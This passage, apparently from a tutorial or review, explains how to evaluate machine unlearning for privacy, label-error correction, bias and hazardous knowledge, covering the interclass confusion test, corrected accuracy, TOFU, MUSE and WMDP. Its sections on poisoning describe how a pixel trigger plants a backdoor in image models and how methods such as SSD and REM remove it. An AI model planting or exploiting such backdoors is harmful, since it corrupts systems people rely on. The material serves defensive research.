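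All these comparisons need retrained models. As with U-LiRA, the company can save compute by running the comparisons on a smaller model, ideally with several classes.

These tests cannot detect two leaks. If the model's list of possible answers still includes the person's name, anyone who reads the list will find it. As with deleted photos, an outsider who saved the old model's answers can also compare them with the new ones and see which name has disappeared.

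## Bias and error removal: behaviour should be corrected

Removing the car seat class was easy to check because the classifier only had to stop giving one answer. Correcting the error caused by the 300 scooters labelled "bicycle" is harder to check because the company wants the classifier to recognise scooters, not just stop calling them bicycles.

Papers use "bias removal" for several different aims. One is to stop the model from ever repeating the wrong labels in the forget set, which is the maximal-error criterion that Kurmanji and colleagues proposed. Another is to stop the model from confusing two classes because of wrong labels, in new photos as well as old ones.

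Bias removal may be needed even when every label is correct. Suppose most sellers photograph bicycles outdoors and scooters indoors. The classifier may then rely on the background and mistake a scooter in the street for a bicycle. The background is a *spurious cue*, a feature that often accompanies a label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. When the cue is a person's sex or skin colour, the model may work worse for one group than for another.

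### Why avoiding the wrong label is not enough

Suppose the classifier has only three categories, "bicycle", "scooter" and "pushchair", and the company tries three unlearning methods. It tests each result on the 300 mislabelled photos and on 100 new scooter photos with verified labels. The figures are invented:

| Method | Forget error | Mislabelled photos now called "scooter" | New scooters called "scooter" |
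|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 300 of 300 | 92 of 100 |
| B | 100% | 0 of 300 | 4 of 100 |
| C | 100% | 300 of 300 | 50 of 100 |

After method B, the classifier labels nearly every scooter as a pushchair. After method C, it labels the 300 photos correctly but still labels half of the new scooters as bicycles. All three methods have a perfect forget error because none of the models repeats the original wrong labels, but only method A has largely ended the confusion.

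Even method A may have left the model relying on a spurious cue, the background. If 90 of the new scooters are indoors and 10 are outdoors, a model that recognises all the indoor ones and only two of the outdoor ones also scores 92. Forget error can't reveal this problem, because the photos that taught the model to rely on the background have correct labels.

If "bicycle" and "scooter" were the only categories, method B's result would be impossible. The classifier would label every scooter photo either "bicycle" or "scooter", so forget error on the mislabelled photos would equal accuracy against their true labels. Method C's result would still be possible, because forget error is measured only on the 300 known photos.

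### The interclass confusion test

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, proposed a test that plants a confusion and checks whether unlearning removes it:

1. Choose two classes, such as cats and dogs, and take the same number of training images from each.
2. Swap the labels, so that these cats carry the label "dog" and these dogs the label "cat".
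3. Train the original model on all the data, including the swapped images.
4. Run the unlearning method with exactly the swapped images as the forget set.
5. Measure errors against the true labels, both on the swapped images and on new images of the two classes.

Errors on the images with swapped labels can show that the model retains individual wrong labels, while errors on new images can show that those labels still affect how it classifies cats and dogs in general.

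Two formulas turn the errors into scores. Let C(a, b) be the number of images of class a that the model labels as b. For the confused classes A and B, Kurmanji and colleagues define

interclass error = [ Σ C(A, k) over k ≠ A + Σ C(B, k) over k ≠ B ] / (all images of A and B)

mix-ups = C(A, B) + C(B, A)

Interclass error is the share of images from the two confused classes that the model misclassifies, whichever wrong class it picks. Mix-ups are the number of these images that it assigns to the other confused class. Goel and colleagues divide this count by the number of images and call the result *targeted error*. A model that guesses at random among ten classes has an interclass error of 90% but a targeted error of 10%, so a low targeted error is weak evidence by itself that the behaviour was corrected.

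Kurmanji and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-5, which has five of the CIFAR-10 classes and 100 training images per class. They swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two classes. The table shows a ResNet's results on the 200 test images from those two classes, averaged over three runs. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Mix-ups (images) | Interclass error | Images assigned to the other three classes |
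|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0 | 56.0% | about 20 |
| Retrained | 18.3 | 24.0% | about 30 |
| SCRUB | 19.7 | 19.0% | about 18 |
| NegGrad+ | 69.0 | 47.5% | about 26 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.3 | 52.0% | about 25 |
| Bad-T | 27.0 | 47.3% | about 68 |

SCRUB reduced the mix-ups from 92.0 to 19.7 images, compared with 18.3 for the retrained model, and made slightly fewer mistakes overall. With so few runs, the small differences between SCRUB and retraining are not meaningful. On the All-CNN network, SCRUB reduced the mix-ups from 80.7 to 18.0, compared with 11.3 after retraining.

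Bad-T's result resembles method B's in the invented example. It removed 65 of the 92 mix-ups between the two swapped classes, but its interclass error barely improved because it misclassified most of those images as one of the three remaining classes instead.

To correct a model's behaviour, an unlearning method needs a source of right answers. Goel and colleagues describe a two-class problem in which half the images of each class have the other class's label. The labels are then unrelated to the images, so the original model can only guess on new ones. A model retrained on the correctly labelled half would do much better. An unlearning method that only erases could not match it, because the original model never learned to tell the classes apart. They conclude that unlearning methods may need the ability to learn, and they expect methods that don't use the retain set to do badly on this test.

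They also compared the interclass confusion test with other tests, using a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from which they removed 4,000 images. When they retrained only the last layer, the class removal test showed no difference from full retraining, but the interclass confusion test showed that much of the confusion remained. Swapping labels at random among all ten classes was less revealing. The model memorised those labels, but they had little detectable effect on new images.

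Passing the test doesn't prove that a method works for other kinds of fault, and Goel and colleagues don't specify a passing score. The tester also has to plant the wrong labels before training. The marketplace could do this with a practice model to choose a method, but the test can't show whether its actual classifier has recovered from the scooters.

### Corrected accuracy, when only some of the faults are known

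For a model already in use, the company needs a measure that works with faults it didn't plant and may not have fully found. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, define one. They call the inputs that the faulty data make the model get wrong the *affected domain*, D_m. It includes new inputs as well as the faulty training examples. *Corrected accuracy* is the share of these inputs that the unlearned model M labels correctly:

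Acc_corr = Pr[ M(x) = y, given that x is in D_m ]

Here y is the true label, even if the training data has a different one. In the invented example, the affected domain includes all scooters, and the three methods score 92%, 4% and 50% on the new scooters. A second measure, *retain accuracy*, is the same share for inputs outside D_m, and it should not fall.

The definition also depends on α, the fraction of the faulty examples that the developer has identified. If 900 scooters are mislabelled and the developer has found 300, α is one third. At α = 1, the best reference is a model retrained without any of the faulty data. Goel and colleagues judge a method by how small α can be before its corrected accuracy falls well below that model's, for instance below 90% of it.

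They assume that the identified examples are a random sample of all the faulty ones. This would hold if the data team checked a random third of its photos, but it might not if the team found the 300 through customer complaints, which may concern only certain kinds of scooter.

The experiments used two kinds of fault. One was interclass confusion, between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and between maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. The other was a *poisoning attack*, in which someone plants training data to make a model misbehave when the input contains a trigger. Goel and colleagues turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of some training images and changed the labels of those images to class zero. A model trained on them learns to predict class zero for any image with the white pixels, so the affected domain is every image with this trigger.

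The poisoning experiments used 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training data, and varied α from 10% to 100%. The confusion experiments on CIFAR-10 required altering 10% of the data to get a clear effect. All results were measured on unseen test images and averaged over three runs.

Retraining gave the highest corrected accuracy when all the faulty data was identified, as expected. But it brought no improvement when fewer than 80% of the poisoned images were identified. Even when 80% are identified, 100 poisoned images (0.2% of the training data) stay in the retain set, and a few such images can be enough for the model to learn the trigger again. Fine-tuning and SCRUB also train on the retain set, and neither did well against the poison.

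Retraining is not the gold standard when some faults remain undetected. For a privacy request, the forget set is complete by definition, and the only problem with retraining is the computation it requires. Goel and colleagues argue that faulty data also poses a statistical problem, because the developer has to infer from a sample of the faults how the undetected ones affected the model. This may be impossible when the sample is small and the fault is hard to detect.

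SSD, which shrinks the parameters most important to the forget set, restored corrected accuracy with only 10% of the poison identified, but it did not help with interclass confusion. Goel and colleagues measured the ratio of each parameter's importance for the forget set to its importance for the retain set. A few parameters had ratios of around 800 for the poison, so SSD could disable the trigger by shrinking them. No ratio reached 200 for the confusion, which suggests that the fault was spread over many parameters. When SSD corrected the poison, it also lowered retain accuracy by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

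Results on PCam, a medical dataset with two classes, confirmed the point about avoiding the wrong label. The model classifies microscope images of lymph node tissue by whether they contain cancer that has spread. Goel and colleagues poisoned the dataset in the same way. SCRUB, which had failed against the poison on CIFAR, did well here even when much of the poison was undetected, because it pushes the model away from the label it had learned, and with two classes the only other label is the correct one.

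Choosing a method's settings was difficult. Settings that give the best overall accuracy can leave corrected accuracy low, because the affected domain may be a tiny part of all inputs, and the developer may not know the true labels needed to measure corrected accuracy. Goel and colleagues chose settings by giving equal weight to overall accuracy and to the share of forget-set images whose predicted label changed. That share has the same weakness as forget error, since a scooter whose label changes from "bicycle" to "pushchair" counts as an improvement even though the new label is also wrong. If the company can afford to verify the labels of a few hundred photos, it should use accuracy on those photos instead of the share of changed labels.

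### Why some undetected faults do more harm

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why retraining failed so abruptly against the poison. Besides the fraction of faults identified, they consider *regularity*, which is how much the faulty examples have in common. Random wrong labels have low regularity. If some stay in the retain set, the model memorises them, but the harm hardly spreads to other images. A trigger has high regularity because every poisoned image has the same pattern and label, so the model can learn the whole pattern from a few leftover examples. Interclass confusion has intermediate regularity.

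Most earlier methods worked for only part of this range. A method designed to find and dampen the parameters behind a trigger failed on random wrong labels, which have no common location in the network. Another method sets aside neurons for memorising individual examples and switches them off after training. It removed random wrong labels but not the trigger, which the network had stored among its general knowledge.

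Schoepf and colleagues propose REM, which adds new neurons to the network during unlearning. It steers the faulty data into them, including faults that nobody has found, and then discards those neurons. The rest of the network can still learn from the retain set. They tested REM with 10% to 100% of the faults identified, on two image collections and two types of network, and it was the only method that did well throughout. Their *healing* metric is accuracy on the corrupted data, scored against the clean labels, so replacing one wrong label with another does not raise the score.

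Other recent methods also work with incomplete information. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report high corrected accuracy with only 10% of the poison identified. Their method, RELOAD, takes one step of gradient ascent, resets selected weights and fine-tunes on the retain set. They poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth as many as Goel and colleagues used in their main experiments, so the results aren't directly comparable. On CIFAR-100, Bad-T beat RELOAD but needed much more computation. Goel and colleagues had found Bad-T poor at this task, which suggests that the rankings depend heavily on the set-up.

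The method in *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) corrects a model's weights when the developer no longer has the training data. It needs only a small set of examples with the same kind of fault, which need not come from the original data. It nearly eliminated the effect of triggers and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. The marketplace could use it even after deleting its old photos, provided that it could collect or make some new mislabelled scooter photos.

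### Ordinary wrong labels

Most wrong labels come from careless annotation instead of an attack. de Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, compared five unlearning methods on such labels and scored them by test accuracy. The table compares three of the methods with the original and the retrained model, on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise that flipped labels between similar classes and on Food-101N, a collection of 310,000 food photos with about 20% wrong labels:

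| Model | CIFAR-10 | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.36% | 71.30% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.53% | 71.19% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.79% | 72.84% |
| Random labels | 92.39% | 73.10% |
| Retrained | 93.27% | 74.19% |

Gradient ascent is the most direct way to raise error on the forget set, but it barely changed test accuracy. de Santana and Cordeiro ran it with a much lower learning rate than the other methods to keep it stable, so it may not have changed the model much. Fine-tuning and random-label training, which both use the correctly labelled data, achieved most of the improvement that retraining did. In single runs on Food-101N, random-label training took 41 minutes and retraining took 422.

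Identifying only some of the wrong labels was less of a problem than identifying only some of the poisoned data. When de Santana and Cordeiro spread wrong labels at random over all classes, accuracy rose steadily as the share of wrong labels identified grew from 25% to 100%. This fits the explanation by Schoepf and colleagues, since random errors have little in common.

Retraining may be a poor target even when the developer has found every fault. De Santana and Cordeiro replaced some training images with randomly labelled pictures of things outside the ten classes. In the marketplace, these might be photos of lamps and sofas. With 60% of the images replaced, the original model was 95.11% accurate on the test set, while a model retrained without the foreign images was 90.98% accurate. They suggest that the foreign images still helped the network learn useful features. The size of the effect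 is doubtful, because the original model had the same 95.11% accuracy with only 30% replaced. If the finding holds, the company might do better to leave such photos in.

### Measuring cues and gaps between groups

With a spurious cue, overall accuracy can look fine while the model fails a small group. A common example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which far more women than men are blond. Suppose a model has to recognise blond hair in 1,000 test photos, with these invented results:

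| Group | Photos | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 140 | 126 | 90% |
| Other women | 400 | 368 | 92% |
| Blond men | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Other men | 450 | 441 | 98% |

Overall accuracy is 93.9%. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy of any group, here 40%. Each group combines a true label with a value of the cue, so measuring it requires test photos labelled with both.

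*Equalized odds* compares groups of people instead. It requires the model to answer "blond" equally often for men and women who are blond, and equally often for men and women who aren't:

Pr[ answer is "blond", given true label y and sex "woman" ] = Pr[ answer is "blond", given true label y and sex "man" ], for both values of y

In the example, the rates for blond people are 90% and 40%, a gap of 50 points. For the others they are 8% and 2%, a gap of 6 points. Many papers report the average of the two differences, called the *average odds difference*, which is 28 points here. Signed differences can cancel out when averaged, so it is safer to report both differences separately.

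A model can satisfy equalized odds by performing equally badly for every group. If it also recognised only 40% of blond women, the 50-point gap would disappear without helping anyone. Worst-group accuracy would still be 40%, which is a good reason to report it alongside the gaps.

Similarity to a good model is no substitute for these measures. Goel and colleagues (2022) prove that two networks can have almost the same weights and test error but differ as much as possible in how accurate they are for different groups.

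### Using unlearning to remove a cue

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model DeBias with Machine Unlearning*, start from a model that tends to predict blond hair for women and black hair for men. To find the bias, they compare examples that differ only in the suspected attribute, such as sex, and check whether the prediction changes. They then use influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributed to the bias, and unlearn the bias with a small set of these matched examples. The method was at least as accurate as other debiasing methods on CelebA, coloured handwritten digits and income data.

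*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) applies several unlearning methods to biased image models and reports little loss of accuracy. It also combines usefulness, fairness, quality and privacy into one score, which averaged 0.62 over three settings. Such a score is hard to interpret because a gain in one component can hide a loss in another.

*Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) provides more detailed evidence. Its datasets include CelebA and Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird over land. No labels are wrong, so there is no natural forget set. Lu and Ji therefore changed four unlearning methods to make the cue, such as the background in Waterbirds, harder to read from the model's features while preserving the model's performance on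 the task.

They also tested whether the cue could come back. For each class, they found the direction in the model's features that separates, for example, water birds over water from water birds over land. They then tripled each image's deviation from the class average along that direction and applied the model's own last layer. If the last layer still relies on the cue, its mistakes should increase. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after this step, averaged over five runs:

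| Model | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.8% | 4.5% | 36.7% | 13.9% |
| Trained on balanced groups | 50.3% | 47.3% | 80.6% | 77.9% |
| DFR | 81.3% | 72.1% | 81.7% | 57.2% |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 38.9% | 10.7% | 81.8% | 46.1% |
| Adapted SCRUB | 28.3% | 8.4% | 57.2% | 24.4% |
| Adapted SalUn | 20.6% | 7.8% | 82.8% | 53.9% |
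| Adapted SSD | 36.8% | 16.7% | 81.1% | 33.3% |

On CelebA, before the cue was amplified, three of the four unlearning methods did as well as training on balanced groups. On Waterbirds, all four improved on the original model but did much worse than DFR, an ordinary debiasing method that retrains only the last layer. So unlearning can reduce reliance on a cue, but these results give developers who have group labels little reason to prefer it to DFR.

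After amplification, the unlearning methods lost much more accuracy on CelebA than balanced training did. Moving the features in random directions had almost no effect, so the losses come from the cue rather than from disturbance in general. But amplification is artificial, and the size of the loss depends on its strength. On CelebA, the average loss was 32.2 points at the standard strength and only 4.2 points at an eighth of it. A large loss suggests that the cue could return if the model changes later, but worst-group accuracy on real photos is a better measure of how the model behaves now.

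After debiasing, a linear probe could still identify the background from the features. Within each class of Waterbirds, its accuracy averaged 84.6%, compared with 85.0% for the original model. This needn't be a failure, as long as the model doesn't use the background to classify the bird.

### When unlearning makes a model less fair

Unlearning for other purposes can also create a gap between groups. Suppose half of the 56 images of water birds over land belong to one photographer, who withdraws them. The forget set is only 0.6% of the data, but a model retrained without it would probably recognise such birds less well. An unlearning method could match the retrained model perfectly and still leave worst-group accuracy lower than before.

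*Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples* (2024) distinguishes this kind of bias, which comes from removing data unevenly, from bias that the unlearning algorithm adds. A company can separate the two by measuring each group's accuracy in the original, retrained and unlearned models. The change from the original to the retrained model is the effect of losing the data, and the difference between the retrained and unlearned models is the effect of the algorithm. A better algorithm can reduce only the second effect, so the company may need new data from the affected group to correct the first.

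*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) tested SISA and Amnesiac on three datasets common in fairness research. Fairness hardly changed when the deleted data were spread evenly, but when the data were spread unevenly, SISA gave fairer results than the other methods. This is another reason not to rely on random forget sets, although two methods are too few to show that exact unlearning is fairer in general.

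A developer can also try to limit the gap during unlearning. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) proposes a method for this and tests it on criminal justice, income and education data. After 20% of the examples were removed at random, the method's accuracy was 64.2%, 81.9% and 71.3%, compared with 65.4%, 81.7% and 72.4% for ordinary retraining. Overall accuracy was therefore about one point lower than with retraining on two datasets and no lower on the third.

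A spurious cue can even interfere with class removal. Suppose the marketplace removes the bicycle class from a classifier that recognises bicycles mainly by their outdoor background. The unlearning method may weaken the link between "outdoors" and "bicycle" without removing what the model learned about bicycles themselves. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (2026) calls this *shortcut unlearning* and finds that it can make a model better at recognising examples of the removed class that lack the usual cue. In the marketplace, the classifier would stop recognising bicycles in the street but might recognise more of those in a living room. A sharp fall in average accuracy on bicycles could hide this, so the company should test indoor and outdoor photos separately.

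## The same choice in language models

Suppose the marketplace also runs a support assistant that is a *language model*, a program that writes text by predicting one word or part of a word (a *token*) at a time. The company fine-tuned a general-purpose model on years of messages between sellers and staff. The seller who closed her account wrote some of those messages, and they mention her address. She wants the company to remove them too.

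Unlike the image classifier, which could give only ten answers, the assistant can reveal an address in any number of ways, so it has no class to stop predicting. Many tests compare its text with a reference answer using ROUGE, which measures word overlap. If the reference is "She lives in Leeds", the wrong answer "She lives in York" shares three of the four words and scores 75%, while the correct Spanish answer, "Vive en Leeds", scores 25%. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) found that multilingual models mixed up languages after unlearning in English only, which made word-overlap scores misleading. It suggests having another language model judge whether two answers contain the same information. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) says such judges are often more accurate than the classical scores.

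One fact can also appear in many documents. Deleting the Harry Potter novels from the training data leaves reviews and fan sites that contain some of the same facts. It is also unclear what forgetting a fact should include. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

Retraining is rarely possible either. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls it computationally infeasible for modern language models, and *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that anyone who had the retrained model wouldn't need unlearning. Researchers often take a model that has never seen certain texts, fine-tune one copy on all of them and another on the retain set only, and use the retain-set copy in place of the retrained model. The marketplace could do the same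 for the seller's messages, because they entered the assistant during fine-tuning, but not for anything the general-purpose model had already learned from the web.

### Measures for each purpose

| Purpose | What to measure | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Verbatim recall, recall of personal facts, membership inference | The retrained model's results |
| Removing a body of knowledge | Accuracy on questions about it, also after rephrasing, further training and compression | Close to guessing, with other abilities intact |
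| Removing a bias | Preference for stereotypes, gaps between groups, general ability | No preference, small gaps, no loss of ability |

Neel and Chang describe a simple test of verbatim recall. The tester gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it reproduces the next words exactly. The test can miss near-copies, since even an extra space between words prevents an exact match.

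### TOFU: forgetting a person

*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is a privacy test by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these authors are fictitious, the models can't have learned about them anywhere else. Each one stands in for a private person whom only one web page mentions.

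The main measure is the *truth ratio*:

R = [ average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) over five wrong answers ] / P(reworded correct answer | question)^(1/length)

The exponent adjusts for length, measured in tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. The correct answer is reworded because training may have made the original wording unusually likely. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.15 on average. The ratio of wrong to correct is 0.25, so the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability. A model that was never trained on text about the author might give 0.30 and 0.27, a ratio of 0.9.

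*Forget quality* is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios over all the forgotten questions. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A forget quality below 0.05 means that the two models' truth ratios differ significantly.

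A high p-value is weaker evidence when there are few questions. With 2 forgotten authors (40 questions), the gap must reach about 0.30 before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 20 authors (400 questions), about 0.10 is enough. The result also depends on the wording of the correct answer. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality changed considerably when computed with the original answers instead of reworded ones.

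TOFU measures usefulness separately, as the harmonic mean of nine scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. A single low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.31 and the ordinary average is 0.81.

The first results, in 2024, were poor. When Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors, none of the four methods reached a forget quality above 0.01. On larger forget sets, the models that reached a high forget quality became unusable.

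The best methods had improved by the time *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on a newer version of the test. Its forgetting score combines four measures of remaining knowledge and is higher when less knowledge remains. Its privacy score combines four membership attacks and is higher when the unlearned model is closer to the retrained one.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
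|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, forgot the most and had the worst privacy score. This is over-forgetting, as with SCRUB on the 100 dogs and PaLM 2 on random strings. SimNPO came first overall because it had the best privacy score of the eight methods and lost no usefulness, although five of the others forgot more.

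Dorna and colleagues tuned the methods for forgetting and usefulness but not for privacy, since a real developer would have no retrained model to tune against. Some methods might therefore do better on privacy with other settings. The ranking also changed when they combined the scores differently. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the three columns. The retrained model gets only 0.58 because extra forgetting raises the score.

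### MUSE: text, facts and membership

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, separate three things that the owner of the data might want. The model shouldn't reproduce the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it trained on it. They measure these as follows:

VerbMem = average ROUGE between the model's continuation of a forgotten passage and the real one

KnowMem = average ROUGE between the model's answer to a question about the forgotten text and the correct answer

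PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

AUC measures how well a membership attack separates forgotten texts from unseen ones, and 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing. In MUSE, an AUC near 0 means the forgotten texts still look like training data, and an AUC near 1 means they look abnormally unfamiliar. A model passes if PrivLeak is between −5% and 5%. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.47 and the unlearned model's is 0.97, PrivLeak is 106%, which clearly indicates over-forgetting.

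MUSE also tests whether the model stays useful, and whether the method copes with larger forget sets and repeated requests. These were some of the 2024 results for BBC news articles:

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | KnowMem on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
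| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) makes the forgotten text less likely while limiting how far the model moves from the original. Here it almost eliminated verbatim recall, but the model could still answer many questions about the articles and failed the privacy test badly. Gradient ascent scores almost perfectly in the first three columns only because it destroyed the model, as the last column shows.

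A lower score counts as better on the first two measures, but the retrained model scores 20.8 and 33.1 because sensible guesses share words with the real text. For privacy, those scores are better targets than zero.

By 2026, at least one method had passed the privacy test on the news articles. *GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak of −3.80% for its own method, while NPO and GradDiff were above 100%. But *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the membership attack behind PrivLeak can vary a lot between random samples of the data, so a result this close to the 5% limit could change with another sample.

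### A model that refuses to talk about someone

Suppose the company trains the assistant to say "I can't help with that" whenever anyone asks about the seller. Suppose also that this changes its replies to questions but has little effect on what it learned from her messages. The results would probably be:

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for her address | Pass | The assistant refuses |
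| Word overlap with the correct answer | Pass | A refusal shares almost no words with it |
| Continuing one of her messages | Fail | The prompt isn't a question, so it doesn't trigger the refusal |
| Truth ratio | Fail | Her real address is still likelier than wrong ones |
| Membership inference | Fail | Her messages are still unusually likely |
| Questions about other sellers | Pass | Nothing else has changed |

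If an assistant refuses only when asked about her name, people can guess that she asked for deletion. An assistant that had never seen her messages would treat her like any other stranger, perhaps by saying that it has no record of her or by making something up.

The 2025 TOFU results include two methods that train models to say "I don't know". IdkNLL had a forgetting score of 0.08, so most of the knowledge was still measurable. IdkDPO, which also makes the original answers less likely, had a forgetting score of 0.56, but its privacy score of 0.06 was even lower than the original model's. Neither method would meet the seller's request well.

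### Removing information or suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that the word "unlearning" now covers two goals. *Removal* means that certain training data no longer influence the model's parameters. *Output suppression* makes certain content less likely to reach users, through further training or a filter around the model. The refusing assistant is an example of suppression.

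They argue that removal and suppression can't replace each other. If a law requires the company to remove data from the model, suppression probably isn't enough. But removal doesn't guarantee that the model will never produce the content. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something resembling Mickey Mouse, because the training data include people's own photos of the character. Similarly, an assistant retrained without the seller's messages might correctly guess something about her health if it has learned about similar people and a user supplies her age and address.

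The two goals can even conflict, because a filter that blocks the seller's address may need to store it. Still, suppression is sometimes what the law requires. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 European ruling under which Google had to hide certain search results in EU countries but didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removal. They consider refusals and filters legitimate as long as nobody uses them as evidence of deletion.

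Bogen and colleagues also say that removal can target only specific pieces of data, not a general concept such as "Spiderman". Triantafillou and colleagues propose a reference model trained without any example of the concept, which gives removing a concept a clear meaning. But as they acknowledge, researchers often don't know which training examples gave a large language model a behaviour, and so can't use this reference as a practical test.

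Cost is another obstacle to removal. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) aims for exact deletion in models with billions of parameters. But according to Bogen and colleagues, exact methods typically require a special training procedure from the start, so a company can't simply apply them to a model it already has.

### WMDP: removing a body of knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the closest of these benchmarks to class removal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. *ICCU* (2026) describes a version with 3,668 questions. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. An unlearned model should score close to that while doing as well as before on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects.

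In the first experiments, the unlearning method CUT reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. The model's overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores fell sharply in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the removed knowledge. SCRUB left accuracy at 45.2% on biology and 38.4% on cybersecurity, and reduced the MMLU score to 53.7%.

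The 25% target is the accuracy expected from random guessing, used because WMDP has no retrained model for comparison. A model never trained on text about biological weapons could probably still answer some questions from ordinary biology, so pushing an unlearned model's accuracy down to 25% may damage knowledge it should keep. A score far below 25% would also be suspicious, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

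A score near 25% may also depend on the form of the questions. In an experiment with models that answer questions about images, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* changed the order of the answer options. The unlearned models then got 25% of the forgotten science questions right, compared with 6% for the retrained model.

The tester should therefore rephrase the questions, and also repeat them after a little further training and after *quantization*, which compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely. The test after further training should use a model that was not trained on the subject as its comparison, as in the relearning tests on image classifiers.

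In one such check by Li and colleagues, linear probes on the CUT models did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as evidence that the method hadn't merely hidden the knowledge. But Yoon and colleagues cite later work on other unlearned models in which further training, quantization or changes to internal activations revealed apparently forgotten information. They conclude that WMDP measures whether a capability is suppressed, not whether training data has been removed.

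### Bias in language models

TOFU, MUSE and WMDP don't measure bias. TOFU deliberately leaves out the unlearning of bad behaviour because it treats that as part of alignment, the separate field of making models follow human values.

A basic stereotype test uses pairs of sentences such as "The mechanic said he was busy" and "The mechanic said she was busy". The tester counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. A model with no consistent preference should do so in about half of the pairs. But a model that has lost its language ability would also score about 50%, because it would rank the sentences almost at random, so the tester has to measure general ability too. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which gradient ascent on toxic comments seriously harmed a model's general usefulness.

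An average of 50% can also hide two opposite biases. If the model strongly prefers men in sentences about mechanics and women in sentences about engineers, the results may cancel out, so the tester should report the result for each occupation separately.

Stereotype tests don't measure whether the assistant serves everyone equally well. The company could test this by writing the same support questions in different dialects and comparing the share of correct answers. As with the image models, it should report the worst group's result as well as the gap between groups, because the gap can also shrink when the better-served group gets worse answers.

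A retrained model is even harder to obtain here than for the mislabelled scooters, because stereotypes can appear in millions of documents, often indirectly, and people disagree about which statements are biased. Some methods instead try to erase a concept such as gender from a model's internal features. Triantafillou and colleagues note that these methods may guarantee only that certain classifiers, such as linear ones, can't recover the concept. That doesn't guarantee fair answers, so the company still has to test what the assistant writes.

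### When measures disagree about the same model

Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures, using a small Llama model and TOFU. They trained 30 models with the information about the authors to be forgotten and 30 without it. A measure's *faithfulness* is how well it separates the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

They then took unlearned models that a measure had judged successful and checked whether that judgement held up after quantization and relearning. For relearning, they trained the models on the forgotten data again and calculated

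robustness = rise in the retrained model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, with a maximum of 1

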